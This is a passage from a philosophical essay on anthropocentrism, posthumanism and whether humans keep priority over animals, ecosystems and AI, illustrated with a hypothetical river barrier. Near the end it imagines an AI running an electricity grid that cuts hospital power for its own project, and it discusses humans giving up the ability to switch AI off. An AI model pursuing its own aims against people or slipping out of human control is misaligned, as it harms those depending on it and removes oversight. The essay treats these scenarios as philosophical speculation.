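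She takes part of this from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Simondon noticed that people treat machines as useful lumps of matter but also fear them as robots with hostile intentions, and so dream of enslaving them to prevent a rebellion. If he was right, the wish to command machines and the fear that they will take over have a common source, and people would need to give up both to form an alliance with machines.

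Baranzoni's main paradox is that people become means in a system that supposedly exists for their benefit. She borrows Floridi's idea of envelopment, in which people redesign homes and institutions to suit AI and then adapt to the results. People supply attention as customers, do hidden data work on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and build online profiles of themselves. She calls the resulting figure *Homo manutentor*, the maintenance man, whose task is to stay with the machine and let it work without criticising it. AI companies present this figure as the end their technology serves, so the human is "as much an end as a means".

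The barrier might have such a person, a night operator who sits beside the manual switch and knows that his manager will sack him if he touches it. Like the Kiwibot operators in Colombia, he is in the loop without being a master, so Biswas Mellamphy's second premise holds for some humans and not for others. Baranzoni makes a similar point about the word "humanity". She argues that when a company claims to act for humanity, somebody has to decide whom the word covers, and that the large technology companies have currently appointed themselves to decide.

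Her evidence is rather weak. Mission statements show how companies want to sound, not how they treat people, and *Homo manutentor* is a caricature, since plenty of people who work with AI routinely criticise it. She also weakens her own claim about domination by accepting, following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, that a hammer can be useful without being only a means to an end. This suggests that people can use things without dominating them.

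Markelj and Celis Bueno give a more concrete version of the paradox in their introduction to the collection. They point out that societies still credit and blame individual humans, through elections, prisons, wages and authorship, while algorithms increasingly manage the same people as data points. Apps present someone scrolling through a feed as an active user in full control, although the feed depends on other users' data, distant data centres, content moderators in poorer countries and lithium mines. People in this position are still held responsible as if they were masters of the technology, but they have little control over it. The night operator would be in the same position if the cellars flooded and the manager asked why he had not used the switch.

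### Speaking for the others

Without a veto, the alliance would still need someone to say what the fish need. In court, the standard arrangement is a human guardian. Dieudonné (2026) explains in *Deconstructing Thinghood = Constructing Personhood?* that many legal systems divide the world into persons and things and give rights only to persons. Campaigners therefore ask for rivers or whales to become legal persons, with humans as their guardians, so that the law can take their own interests into account.

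*Über die Deterritorialisierung von Recht* (Affolter, 2024), a book review, cites a count of 409 rights of nature initiatives in 39 countries in 2020, including constitutional rights and laws for rivers, glaciers, forests and lagoons.

Doris Schweitzer's 2021 article in Nature and Culture asks whether "rights of things" overcome the strict legal divide between *persona* (person) and *res* (thing). These rights look like a posthumanist approach to law because they move humans away from the centre, but Schweitzer instead identifies "a re-centralization of humans within a given milieu".

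The barrier suggests how this could happen. Suppose a court declares the fish legal persons. A human guardian sues to keep the gate open, human lawyers argue about migration, and a human judge decides how much harm is acceptable. The fish would gain protection, and might well benefit from the gate staying open more often. But they would not gain control, and several more people would be making decisions about the river.

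Dieudonné mentions that criminal and church courts in some European states once tried animals as defendants. This gave the animals a place in legal proceedings that modern law would deny them, but humans brought the charges, argued the case and passed sentence, and it is hard to see how the animals benefited.

Schweitzer wrote only that rights of things do not *necessarily* push against anthropocentrism, so in some cases they might. The Whanganui River may be one such case. According to the German book *Die Rechte der Natur*, Māori tribes fought the New Zealand government for decades over who owned the river. In the Māori view, the river is a sacred ancestor, so humans cannot own it as they own lifeless things. The river's rights now include property rights, and its human guardians speak for it as a relative rather than an asset, which limits what they can reasonably claim on its behalf.

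How much an alliance needs human spokespeople depends on the partner. Animals can partly show what they want through their behavior. For example, researchers have measured how much hens want a nest by making them push through weighted doors to reach it. The researchers designed the test, but the hens decided whether to push, so the results could contradict what people expected. A river can't show preferences this way, so people have to decide what is good for it.

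Sætra doubts that a robot's words and actions express preferences of its own, because he doubts that it owns its actions or can be responsible for them. This doubt applies even to an AI system that can state a preference in perfect English and so appears the easiest partner to consult. If the barrier's computer produced a request to give fish more weight, the residents would want to know whether its supplier would profit from the change, for example by selling fish ladders.

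### Likeness to humans

The residents also have to decide which creatures get a weight. They might give otters 0.8 and eels 0.1, mainly because otters have appealing faces and hold hands. Biswas Mellamphy complains that reformers have often done something like this, extending concern to whatever resembles humans.

The law has the same tendency. *Beyond animal welfare*, an article on legal paths to animal rights, notes some progress towards legal personhood for elephants and great apes, but says that cognitive thresholds limit it. An eel is unlikely to meet them. Something similar may happen with AI. Cybernetic Forests' *Searching for Posthumanist AI* objects to enthusiasts who call sceptics arrogant for valuing human culture above machine intelligence. It points out that the machines "conveniently speak our languages", and is more open to the stories of birds, fish or mushrooms. This is a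 good challenge to anyone whose first nonhuman ally is a chatbot, because they have chosen the nonhuman that sounds most like them.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, try to remove the preference for likeness altogether. They describe the usual method as choosing a property that is sufficient for moral status, such as sentience, checking whether a being has it, and granting or refusing the status accordingly. They think people actually do the reverse. People first respond to some of the beings they meet as beings that matter, and only afterwards find the properties that justify the response. Industrial farming, for example, turns a "who" into a "what" by defining animals as raw materials before anyone asks about sentience. On their account, moral standing comes from relationships and can change with them.

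Sætra objects that relational accounts still depend on properties, because people relate to other beings on the basis of what those beings are like. Someone who claims to ignore species and look only at relationships will probably end up valuing much the same creatures as before. He gives the example of Paro, a robotic seal. If an actual relationship creates the obligation, a person who has grown fond of one Paro owes nothing to the others. If the potential for a relationship is enough, then all Paros qualify, but only because of a property they share.

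Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties. They count properties as they appear to people within a relationship, not as facts about a being considered alone. This is consistent, but it doesn't help an eel that passes under the barrier at night, because no one notices it, whereas a furry robot with large eyes appears to need care. Sætra also worries about the opposite mistake, since people can grow attached to a child's security blanket or, as in the film *Cast Away*, a volleyball.

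His more important objection is that the approach makes human responses the source of moral standing. He calls this a new anthropocentrism, though not human chauvinism, and suggests that its supporters might do better to accept the label "weak anthropocentrism" and defend the position. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to his point about properties but not to this one. They say that humans need not be the moral reference point, but also report Coeckelbergh's view that moral standing "depends on human subjectivity in important ways". Their approach no longer requires a list of humanlike traits, but humans still decide which entities have moral standing.

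An alliance could do better with a rule that does not depend on anyone's sympathy, such as one that gives a weight to every species the barrier harms. Biologists can count dead eels without feeling any kinship with them, even though people recognise harm most easily when it resembles their own. Likeness is therefore the easiest of the four to remove from an alliance's rules, even if its members still feel more for species that resemble them.

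### Human concepts

Even if the residents chose a generous weight, included the eels and appointed an honest guardian, their calculation would still rest on human ideas. They would be assuming that dry cellars and blocked fish belong on a single scale. Even the equality at w = 1 depends on the units, which people choose. If the ecologists measured harm to fish in units half as large, N would become −60, and the residents would need w = 0.5 to get the same score of −20.

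Biswas Mellamphy thinks human-centredness is hard to overturn because nearly all the available concepts come from human-centred traditions. Several writers find the same difficulty in particular concepts. *In the break (of rights and representation)* (2023) argues that giving rights to nonhumans moves the human figure away from the centre of law but keeps the category of the subject, the individual who holds rights. The article turns instead to critical Black studies, which describes ways of living together that refuse this category. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, asks whether robot ethics has examined relationships deeply enough when considering autonomy, agency and responsibility. The AI Now Institute reports a common criticism that posthumanisms still centre Western notions of the human.

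In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) discuss the computational linguist Emily Bender, who separates the form of language from its meaning. She defines meaning as the connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. She argues that language models learn from form alone and so have no access to meaning, but that readers imagine a mind behind the text. She worries that this habit may lead people to treat other humans as less than human.

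Hayles replies that this view assumes "human cognition is the only cognition that really counts". Tobias Rees adds that Bender's idea of meaning dates only from the early twentieth century. Celis Bueno and Markelj side with the critics and want to study the wider systems in which people and machines produce text together.

However, critics of human-centredness can be accused of it too. *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously* (2020) warns that AI brings a traditional humanist logic into designs that are meant to go beyond the human. In this view, smart objects are things people think with, not things that make sense of the world themselves, and designers who treat them as thinkers are projecting a human idea of intelligence onto them. The accusation therefore cannot settle whether a language model thinks, because it applies both to people who say it does and to people who deny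 it.

An alliance cannot remove human concepts from its human members, but by Mylius's distinction, starting from a human point of view does not in itself privilege humans. Geologists, for example, use the human idea of a million years to describe a world without people. Concepts become a form of human priority when they leave something out, as they would if the ecologists counted dead fish but had no measure for fish that failed to breed. The alliance can correct such an omission once it notices it.

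Some posthumanists want to keep some humanist ideas. *Sapience + Care*, an article on reason and responsibility in posthuman politics, examines whether certain humanist ideas might help feminist posthumanists achieve their aims. Reason and responsibility seem likely to survive, because revising an alliance's rules requires someone to notice that they need to change and explain why to the others.

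### A priority that the relationship can revise

Posthumanists can accept most of this and still deny that humans remain masters. A master decides what counts and the servant cannot change those terms, whereas in an alliance the other partners affect the terms, including the role that humans have. Human priority would then be provisional, and posthumanists can argue that this differs from mastery in kind and not only in degree.

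Gunkel and Coeckelbergh partly support this reply. They want to replace "one-way imposition" with mutual recognition, and they deny that standing becomes arbitrary once it depends on relationships. When a community has established that a being matters, that is a social fact no individual can change at will. They quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott on standards that people must establish together and renew repeatedly.

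For the barrier, suppose the alliance starts with w = 0.2 and agrees to raise it by 0.1 after every year in which fish numbers fall. After one bad year, w is 0.3 and closing scores 1, so the gate still closes. After a second bad year, w is 0.4 and closing scores −2, so the gate stays open. The residents can lower the weight only after two years' notice and a public hearing. People wrote these rules and could eventually repeal them, but a resident who wants the gate closed tonight cannot reset the weight.

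This seems different in kind from a council that sets the weight each evening and promises to be kind. The test is whether the relationship can move the arrangement to a position its human members currently dislike and keep it there for a while. If the council can cancel the rule the same day, the talk of revision has no practical effect. Even under the stricter rule, the fish influence the weight mainly by dying, which is a poor form of participation.

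The reply works less well for machines. Sætra notes that mutuality is central to relational ethics about animals, whereas relational robot ethics seems to ignore what happens inside the robot. Partners cannot revise the terms of their relationship mutually unless each contributes something of its own, and what the barrier's computer contributes comes from its supplier.

None of this refutes Biswas Mellamphy, who had already called the surviving anthropocentrism weak. She could point out that humans agreed on the rule for revising the rules. That would certainly be a human priority, whether or not it would be a fault.

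Posthumanists can also answer that H, which nobody in the example has questioned, may change because the relationship shapes what people want. After ten years beside an open gate, the residents may have moved their belongings out of the cellars and come to enjoy watching the fish return. Closing might then be worth only 6 to them, and the gate would stay open at any weight of 0.2 or more. The residents would have the same formal powers but less wish to use them against the fish. The process could also run the other way, since residents who had lived behind a closed gate for ten years might no longer remember that the river had fish.

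## Whether the remaining human priority is a fault

Biswas Mellamphy treats the human-centredness that survives in relational alliances as something critical posthumanists have failed to escape. By then, environmental philosophers had been debating for decades whether human-centredness is wrong at all. According to *Beyond Anthropocentrism* (Attfield, 2011), most of those who wrote in the early 1970s thought it was, but a later group tried to justify it, partly in the hope that environmental values could then become human values.

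### Norton's weak anthropocentrism

Bryan Norton, an American environmental philosopher, belongs to the later group. In *Environmental ethics and weak anthropocentrism*, Norton (1984) rejected the assumption that an adequate environmental ethic must be non-anthropocentric. He thought weak anthropocentrism was enough, and he distinguished it from the strong form using two kinds of preference.

A felt preference, such as wanting a hamburger, is a desire or need that a particular experience can satisfy, at least for a while. A considered preference is one a person would express after careful thought, including a judgment that it fits a world view they have good reason to hold. That world view includes well-supported science as well as moral and aesthetic ideals. Strong anthropocentrists explain all value by the satisfaction of felt preferences. Weak anthropocentrists also find value in whatever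 bears on the ideals people use to form considered preferences.

Someone who counts only felt preferences can tell a man who eats a hamburger every day that beef is running short or that other people want it more, but not that there is anything wrong with wanting it. A weak anthropocentrist may be able to criticize the desire itself while appealing only to human values. Suppose the man believes that people should not wreck the places they live in, and then learns how much forest ranchers clear for cattle. His daily hamburger now conflicts with his own ideals.

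Norton also thinks nature is valuable because it can change what people want, which he calls transformative value. A girl whose aunt bribes her to go birdwatching may come home caring about the marsh. If developers drain the marsh, they remove a way for people to acquire better preferences. But a trip to a casino could also leave the girl loving roulette, so Norton still needs ideals to explain why one change is an improvement and the other isn't.

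He also claims that environmental ethics cannot be only about fairness between individuals, because decisions that allocate resources over very long periods need principles of their own. He bases this partly on a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A policy that exhausts a country's soil affects where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. A century later, the people living on the poor soil cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. The policy still seems wrong, so the wrong must lie in something other than unfairness to those people.

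### Whether the policies converge

Norton later proposed that the argument over human-centredness matters less in practice than philosophers suppose. *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* (Norton, 2008) restates his convergence hypothesis, which is that human-centred and nature-centred policies should turn out much the same, given a broad enough view of human values and a reasonable view of what it means for nature to have intrinsic value (value apart from its usefulness). An earlier version, in *Conservation and Preservation* (Norton, 1986), relied on a long time scale, over which whatever is good for the whole range of human values is also good for nature.

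The more profitable use of a forest can depend on how far ahead people plan. A hypothetical company can earn £100 million by clearing its forest now, or £5 million a year by logging it lightly for as long as it stands. Over ten years, clearing earns twice as much. The two options earn the same over twenty years, and over fifty years light logging earns £250 million. People who plan for their grandchildren would keep the forest, and so would people who care about it for its own sake.

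However, the company could also clear the forest and invest the money. At 6 per cent interest, £100 million earns £6 million a year, which is more than the forest yields, however long the time scale. Keeping the forest earns more only if interest rates stay below 5 per cent. Norton could fairly answer that this calculation leaves out most human values, since people also get beauty, solitude and clean water from forests. His hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how broad a range of values is counted, as well as on the length of time.

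The main objection is that the two kinds of policy will sometimes diverge, however broadly people think about their own good. They might diverge, for example, if a town wanted to drain the only desert spring where a certain snail lives, and nobody eats the snail, studies it or finds it pretty. Westra (1997), in *Why Norton’s Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics*, argues that weak anthropocentrism gives no answer in difficult cases, and that solving them requires an ecocentric ethic, one that gives moral weight to whole ecosystems.

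Norton might say that many people hold an ideal of not wiping out other species, so draining the spring would go against human values. The policies would then converge on saving the snail, but only because the human ideal already contains what the nature-centred side wanted. Defining human values more broadly makes convergence more likely but less informative. Norton insists that the hypothesis is empirical, but to test it, someone would have to fix a list of human values before looking at the policies.

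Rolston observes in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics* that Norton proposes, predicts and promotes convergence. Promoting it is reasonable, since environmentalists get more done when they agree. But if they agree because Norton has persuaded them to cooperate, their agreement is poor evidence that human interests coincide with nature's.

Kopnina, Washington and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropocentrism*, doubt that human-centred motives are reliable enough, arguing that they help the environment only when people are conscious of a direct benefit to themselves. This claim seems too strong. Norton says he has put a lot of effort into restoring wolf habitat, mainly to benefit people who have not been born yet.

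The encyclopedia article *Environmental Ethics* points out that even complete agreement on policy would not show that anthropocentrism is true. If two patients take the same pill, one on a doctor's advice and the other because of a horoscope, their shared choice is not evidence for horoscopes.

The philosopher Katie McShane grants, for the sake of argument, Norton's hypothesis that the two theories recommend the same actions, but argues that they cannot recommend the same feelings. Love, respect and awe don't fit well with a belief that their object matters only because it serves human interests. Someone who thought of a friend that way would hardly count as loving the friend.

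Norton answers that he loves wolves, Van Gogh's paintings and his dog Max without believing that they have value independently of humans. He accuses McShane of treating every human interest as selfish. He is also wary of judging environmentalists by the purity of their motives. He recalls that in the 1980s some deep ecologists classed Gifford Pinchot with the robber barons, even though Pinchot had saved 172 million acres of American forest for the public.

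Norton is probably right that anthropocentrists love their dogs, but McShane need not deny it. She is asking whether their theory agrees with their feelings. When Max is ill, Norton presumably wants him to get better for Max's own sake, and it takes some effort to redescribe that wish in terms of human values.

### Two meanings of "weak"

Norton and Biswas Mellamphy mean different things by "weak anthropocentrism". Norton is asking where value comes from, and his anthropocentrism is weak because it counts considered ideals as well as immediate wants. Biswas Mellamphy, who is mostly asking about power and standing, uses the term for a position in which humans have given up mastery but kept some special status.

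A person can therefore be weakly anthropocentric in one sense but not the other. A forester like Pinchot may decide everything that happens in a forest and do it for the sake of beauty and future generations. He is weakly anthropocentric by Norton's definition, but in Biswas Mellamphy's scheme he looks much more like a master. A posthumanist who shares control with animals and keeps only an emergency stop is weakly anthropocentric in Biswas Mellamphy's sense, but might also believe that a wolf's life would be valuable if humans had never existed, which Norton does not accept.

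Norton shows that people can criticise greed and protect forests while drawing only on human values. This undermines the assumption that calling a view anthropocentric is enough to condemn it. However, his defence of weak anthropocentrism does not directly answer Biswas Mellamphy, because it leaves open whether humans should be in charge.

### The human standpoint

Many defenders of anthropocentrism argue that some of it is unavoidable. The philosopher Frederick Ferré called this part perspectival anthropocentrism, because humans "have no choice but to think as humans". He did not mean this as an excuse for exploitation. In *Personalistic Organicism*, Ferré (1994) was appalled by the damage that heedless human-centred individualism had done to the earth, and equally repelled by the opposite extreme, in which the good of a beehive-like whole overrides everything that persons value.

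In *Anthropocentrism*, the political theorist Tim Hayward (1997) develops the point into a case against using "anthropocentrism" as an accusation. He begins by separating mistakes about the world from mistakes in ethics. People who thought the universe revolved around humanity were wrong about the universe, but it does not follow that people are wrong to care about humans. A modern astronomer could know how small the earth is and still be cruel to dogs, so the ethical charge needs its own argument.

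Hayward says some human-centredness is harmless or even good. People have legitimate interests, and the philosopher Mary Midgley thought they are right to have a particular regard for their own kind. People may also need to learn to treat each other decently before they can treat other species decently.

He thinks the real faults are better called speciesism and human chauvinism. Speciesism is arbitrary discrimination on the basis of species. If it is wrong to hurt humans needlessly because they can suffer, it is arbitrary to ignore the suffering of a fish. Human chauvinism is a disposition to define the relevant differences in ways that always favor humans. A chauvinist may say that animals lack language and, when researchers find something like language in animals, say that the relevant difference had always been grammar.

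Evidence can in principle correct speciesism. For example, it can refute the claim some anglers make that fish feel no pain. Chauvinism is harder to prove, because a person who changes a definition may honestly be making it more precise.

Hayward argues that people cannot avoid using human cases as a benchmark. If someone declared a feature of the world valuable for a reason unconnected with anything humans have ever valued, nobody would know how to act on it. An ethic has to guide human action, so humans must be able to connect its values with some they already understand. Using this benchmark does not always put humans first. A person who compares a mink's life with the fur trim on a coat, by standards that humans devised, may well conclude that the mink's life matters more.

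This argument makes a convincing case for having some human reference point, but it leaves a lot of room in choosing one. Nearly all living things can flourish or fail as humans can, but very few can do algebra. Hayward offers no rule for choosing between these comparisons, and chauvinism is most likely to enter through that choice.

William Grey, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, defended human-centredness. According to a student essay published by PERC, a research centre at Goldsmiths in London, Grey thought people could escape it only by looking at the world through "cosmic rather than human spectacles". Since nobody can do that, the demand to give up anthropocentrism would be absurd.

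Plumwood, whose master model Biswas Mellamphy applies to AI, replied that Grey had misunderstood the demand. Everyone sees from some position, but that does not require putting oneself first. A man who hears his baby crying at night can notice that his wife has already been up twice, and go himself. He cannot leave his own point of view, but that would not excuse him for staying in bed. Humans can likewise recognise a hen's distress with human senses and concepts, and give it weight.

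The reply seems decisive against Grey. Hayward could accept nearly all of it, since he says that a white man cannot help seeing with a white man's eyes but can avoid being racist. He and Plumwood disagree mainly about vocabulary. Hayward would drop "anthropocentrism" and condemn speciesism and chauvinism, while Plumwood keeps the word for much the same faults. She has more reason to object to his benchmark, because she had criticised reformers for raising the status of whoever most resembled the people at the top.

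The dispute is also political. Hayward thinks critics who blame humanity in general excuse the people who are actually responsible. Poachers who wipe out a species serve a small group, and most other people may oppose them. Companies that test drugs on animals may intend the benefits only for patients who can pay. Palmblad (2026), in *The Inhuman Condition*, similarly complains that environmental sacrifices in the name of humanity do not benefit humans as a species.

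This fits whaling better than cheap chicken, which huge numbers of people eat. Kopnina and colleagues add that if people must deal with human inequality before they protect the environment, wildlife may go unprotected indefinitely. Hayward says only that campaigners for justice and for nature often have the same opponents, not that inequality must come first. Sometimes they don't have the same opponents, as when poor farmers want to shoot the elephants that trample their crops.

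The political theorist Robyn Eckersley suggests a practical test for what she provocatively calls "human racism", or prejudice against the nonhuman. She says it shows best when people have plenty of choice. Residents who close a river barrier during a dangerous flood reveal little about their attitude to fish, but they reveal a good deal if they could install a cheap fish pass and pretend that none exists.

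Her test helps judge the priority that humans keep in an alliance, since humans with a veto might use it only in emergencies or whenever the fish cause them any loss. Humans cannot avoid having a human standpoint, but that does not excuse the second use. Zucker's *Ferré, Organicistic Connectedness* makes this kind of criticism of Ferré's own work, describing it as still speciesist.

### Responsibility as priority or burden

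Humans may have more to do once they stop regarding themselves as the centre of the world. Herbrechter argues that humans became what they are through entanglement with biological, technical and other partners. As a result, he thinks, they now have to make decisions in the best interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman. He wants to keep moving humans away from the centre, but warns them against arguing away their own role during an ecological crisis.

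This sounds contradictory, since whoever makes decisions for the whole planet has a fairly central position, but it makes more sense if we separate deciding from benefiting. A woman who manages her orphaned nephew's inheritance makes every decision about the money and may not spend any of it on herself. On Herbrechter's view, human responsibility is similarly both a priority and a burden, because humans keep priority in making decisions but lose any right to put their own interests first.

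But an aunt who manages her nephew's money has to account for it. A court can remove her, and the nephew can sue her when he grows up. Humans who act for eels or forests answer only to other humans. Herbrechter says the task requires empathy, benevolence, disinterestedness and political change. The first three are virtues of the people who decide, and only political change could give anyone else the power to check those people.

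Colonial history is a reason to worry about this. European colonisers often described their rule as a duty to the people they ruled, and in 1899 Rudyard Kipling called it "the white man's burden". Some of them no doubt meant it. But describing their rule this way made it easier to overlook how much they profited from it, and the people they ruled had no say in whether it should end.

Colonised people could govern themselves and had done so, whereas fish cannot negotiate with a town council, so the comparison does not show that human responsibility for nature is a pretence. It does suggest that we can tell whether a responsibility is a burden or a privilege by asking what the people who hold it have to give up and whether anyone can take it away from them. Someone who gives up building on a flood plain has accepted a burden, but the responsibility remains a privilege for a company that announces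 its stewardship of a river and changes nothing.

Herbrechter's "humans" also covers people in very different positions. An oil company director and a woman who fishes to feed her family differ greatly in their responsibility for the climate and their power to do anything about it.

### Race, colonialism and the status of being human

Scholars of race and colonialism object that posthumanists often write as if everyone had enjoyed the human status they propose to give up. In a 2021 essay for the Critical Posthumanism network, the literary scholar Caroline Koegler quotes Zakiyyah Iman Jackson's question, "What and crucially whose conception of humanism are we moving beyond?"

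One of Koegler's examples is the Anthropocene, the proposed name for a period in which humans have altered the whole planet. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg argue that a small group of capitalists, whom they call "a clique of White British men", set off the process that people now blame on the species. Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin propose 1610 as the starting date because atmospheric carbon dioxide dipped around then. The dip followed the European invasion of the Americas, when disease, war, enslavement and famine cut the population from an estimated 54–61 million to about 6 million. Describing humans as a whole as the masters of nature would include the people who died, which would be grotesque.

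One version of the objection is about timing. Cary Wolfe, himself a posthumanist, acknowledged that marginalised people might be sceptical when academics ask them to give up the humanist idea of the subject just as they are about to gain its privileges.

Jackson finds this picture patronising because it shows formerly colonised people asking white people to accept them as human. She argues that African diasporic literature does more than plead for that recognition, and that its writers rework the relation between human and animal in several ways. They already recognise, without help from posthumanists, that the idea of the human has problems.

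Koegler cites the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who thought the slaveowner really believed that some human beings are slaves, contrary to the usual assumption that slavery worked by denying that slaves were human. A master who punished a slave for running away, for example, was treating the slave as someone who could understand a rule and choose to break it. Jackson likewise describes slavery as producing a kind of human, and says that including people in the category "human" is no remedy.

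Softening the boundary between humans and animals did not help either. Around the turn of the nineteenth century, scientists began to describe the difference as one of degree. Franz Joseph Gall, the inventor of phrenology, saw species as sharing features to different extents. Such ideas let people accept that everyone was human and still rank groups of humans along the same scale. Posthumanists who favor gradual boundaries ought to take this seriously, because a scale that runs from apes to humans can also be used to place some humans closer to apes.

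Koegler finds a milder form of the problem in current writing. In a conversation about renaming the Anthropocene the "Plantationocene", one scholar described plantations as the slavery of plants, a second agreed, and Haraway added microbes. Haraway mentions people elsewhere in the conversation, but Koegler thinks only as an afterthought. Koegler also distrusts lists such as "racism, classism, sexism", because they make these things seem to work alike. The same caution applies to Eckersley's "human racism". An insult can make people pay attention, but the history of racism includes courts and legislatures declaring people both human and unequal, and hens have no such history.

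Herbrechter acknowledges part of this when he writes that people who were never considered "fully" human may already be posthuman, in a political rather than a technological sense. This description is generous in some ways, but people whose grandparents could not vote may not welcome it.

A better posthumanist answer is that human status has at least two parts. It protects people from one another, through rights to vote, to own property and not to be property. It has also licensed people to treat nonhumans as they like. Posthumanists can ask everyone to give up the licence but keep the protection, and even extend it to those who still lack it. Those who have used the licence most, such as the owners of mines and plantations, would lose the most by giving it up.

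The answer works only if the two parts can be separated, and Plumwood's history suggests that people have used one ranking to support the other. Weakening human priority in every respect and hoping that equality among humans survives is therefore risky. An alliance would do better to secure equal rights for its human members first in its rules. That is a human priority, but it seems justified, because a rule that no person may own another takes nothing from a river.

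### From animals and ecosystems to machines

Nearly all these arguments began with animals and ecosystems, and some carry over to machines better than others. Joan Llorca Albareda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, compares the two debates in *Anthropological Crisis or Crisis in Moral Status* (2024) and notes that philosophers in both usually begin by looking for a property that gives a being moral status.

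Defenders of animals, however, mostly appeal to sentience, so a hen does not need to be intelligent to have a moral claim. AI systems instead attract attention because they seem to reason and act, which makes them look more like moral agents than like beings that can suffer. Showing that hens matter therefore does not show that an intelligent machine does. If the machine could suffer, ignoring this would be speciesist in Hayward's sense or very close to it, but intelligence without the capacity to suffer would not give it the same claim.

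Another approach, taken by Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, bases moral status on relationships. Llorca Albareda agrees that relationships with technology have moral importance. His examples include the ultrasound scanner, which shows expectant parents an image of the fetus. The image arouses affection, and because doctors use scans to look for disease, parents also begin to see the fetus as something that could come to harm. The scanner has changed how they see their responsibilities, but nobody owes it anything as a result. A technology can therefore matter greatly to morality without having moral status.

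The first of his three arguments against making moral status entirely relational is about human nature. Some philosophers say that humans have no fixed properties and can become whatever their relationships make of them. But this openness probably depends on properties such as consciousness or reason, without which culture could not shape people as it does.

The second is close to Sætra's objection that relationships depend on what the partners are like. Latour often said that a speed bump tells drivers how to behave, but it can affect them only because it is hard.

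The third is ethical. If status depends only on how people relate to things, a community could value pencils as highly as people, or value some people no more than pencils. A theory of moral status should protect those whom others ignore. The history that Koegler describes gives us reason to worry about a theory that makes moral status depend on a community's attitudes.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say they never meant to abolish properties, so they might answer that this objection applies only to a cruder view than theirs. Llorca Albareda also wants to keep both properties and relationships, and suggests two ways of combining them. In one, a being's own properties make valuable relationships possible, as friendship seems to require a mind that can return it. In the other, relationships bring out valuable properties that would not otherwise appear. For example, a child learns to speak only if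 somebody talks to it.

He also mentions the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that rational beings can value things for their own sake even if those things have no moral properties of their own. This would cover a mountain, and probably a steam engine. The idea is close to Norton's love of Van Gogh, and it applies rather too easily to machines. A museum may refuse to scrap an early computer because people treasure it, but that doesn't entitle the computer to a share of control.

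The convergence hypothesis applies poorly to machines. Norton expects human-centred and nature-centred policies to converge because humans are large, complex animals whose well-being is bound up with that of other species. Human well-being does not depend in this way on the well-being of chatbots, if they have any. If machines turn out to have interests, such as continuing to run, they might compete with people for electricity and land. Looking after long-term human interests would probably save many forests, but there is no similar reason to expect it to protect machines.

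Hayward's benchmark also becomes less reliable for language models. When a dog yelps, people can compare it with a human who cries out, and common ancestry gives them some reason to think that similar bodies produce similar feelings. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe pain in human terms whether or not it feels anything. Ye, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum who writes about consciousness in animals and AI, thinks people can't avoid starting from the human case. Ye considers this pernicious if they make specifically human traits a requirement for consciousness, but benign if they use human experience as a provisional reference and stay open to other forms of consciousness.

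Chauvinism is particularly hard to identify here. People once thought that playing chess well required real understanding, and they dropped the idea after machines began to win. They may have changed the standard so that machines would not meet it, or they may equally have honestly discovered that chess requires less than they had supposed.

One part of the criticism does transfer. Davion applied the ecofeminist criticism of paired opposites, such as reason over nature, to the idea of intelligence in AI research, and argued that it helps explain the direction of research programmes. This criticism is of the people who design machines and what they count as intelligent, so it would hold even if no machine ever had interests of its own.

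As long as a machine has no interests, people who keep the power to switch it off are not speciesist, and their priority over it wrongs nobody. Evidence that an AI system had interests could change that. A vet who puts down a dog needs a reason related to the dog's suffering or to danger to others, and people who switched off an AI system with interests would need a reason of that kind. They could no longer justify it just by saying that the system was only a machine, although they could still point out that nobody else could answer for what it did.

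## Out of the loop: control without human priority

People who can switch a machine off keep some priority over it, even if they never do. In Biswas Mellamphy's third stance, they would give up that ability too.

A driverless car, like an airbag, works without human control but still serves people. In *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, Biswas Mellamphy describes a more radical possibility, a posthumanism in which "nonhuman rationales would be prioritized".

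Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and there is not enough power for everyone. If it turns off the street lights to keep the hospitals running, humans have lost control but their interests still come first. If it cuts power to the hospitals because it needs the electricity for a project of its own, humans have lost both control and priority. People might understand the project, or they might lack the concepts to make sense of it.

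### Speculation instead of norms

Biswas Mellamphy offers no rules for such a world because she thinks nearly all the concepts available for writing them come from human-centred traditions. The work therefore has to be "speculative rather than normative". For example, an engineer can say how an AI should time traffic lights because travellers want to get home. Nobody could write a similar rule for an AI whose purposes had nothing to do with people, because nobody would know what counted as doing well.

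She can still ask what it would be like to live under such a system. According to her Western University profile, her recent work asks why people would see AI's greater power as a threat. People may fear losing control for bad reasons, such as pride. But they also have a good reason, because they want to know whether whoever governs them cares what happens to them, and in this scenario they have no grounds for believing that the system does.

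She combines speculation with fairly familiar norms at the end of the essay, where she hopes that critical and speculative ideas will encourage relationality, solidarity and care between humans and nonhumans. These norms suit a partnership on the loop, but an AI that had left human-centred values behind might have no use for solidarity.

The essay is also unclear about what would happen to humans. She writes in one place of futures that include humans without privileging them, and in another of phasing humans out. These are very different, because a group can lose a privilege without being removed. Most of Britain's hereditary peers, for example, lost their seats in parliament in 1999 but remained citizens.

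### Roden's disconnection thesis

Biswas Mellamphy takes much of her theory from Roden, whose own claim is narrower. Roden asks what would make a descendant of humans no longer human. He rejects a traditional answer, that it would lack some essential human property such as moral reasoning, because the best scientific explanations of living things and societies make no use of essences. If the traditional answer were right, people could judge each possible future by which essential properties it removed. Roden prefers to treat a species as a single large individual, spread over space and time, rather than as a type with required traits.

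He therefore defines humanity by membership of a network he calls the Wide Human, which includes people as well as domesticated animals, languages, cities, phones and toothbrushes. Something belongs as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something in return. For example, financial markets would stop without people, and people could not divide large numbers without written numerals and a method somebody taught them.

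A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of this network or by an earlier wide descendant. Genetically engineered children would qualify, and so would artificial intelligences. On Roden's definition, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if:

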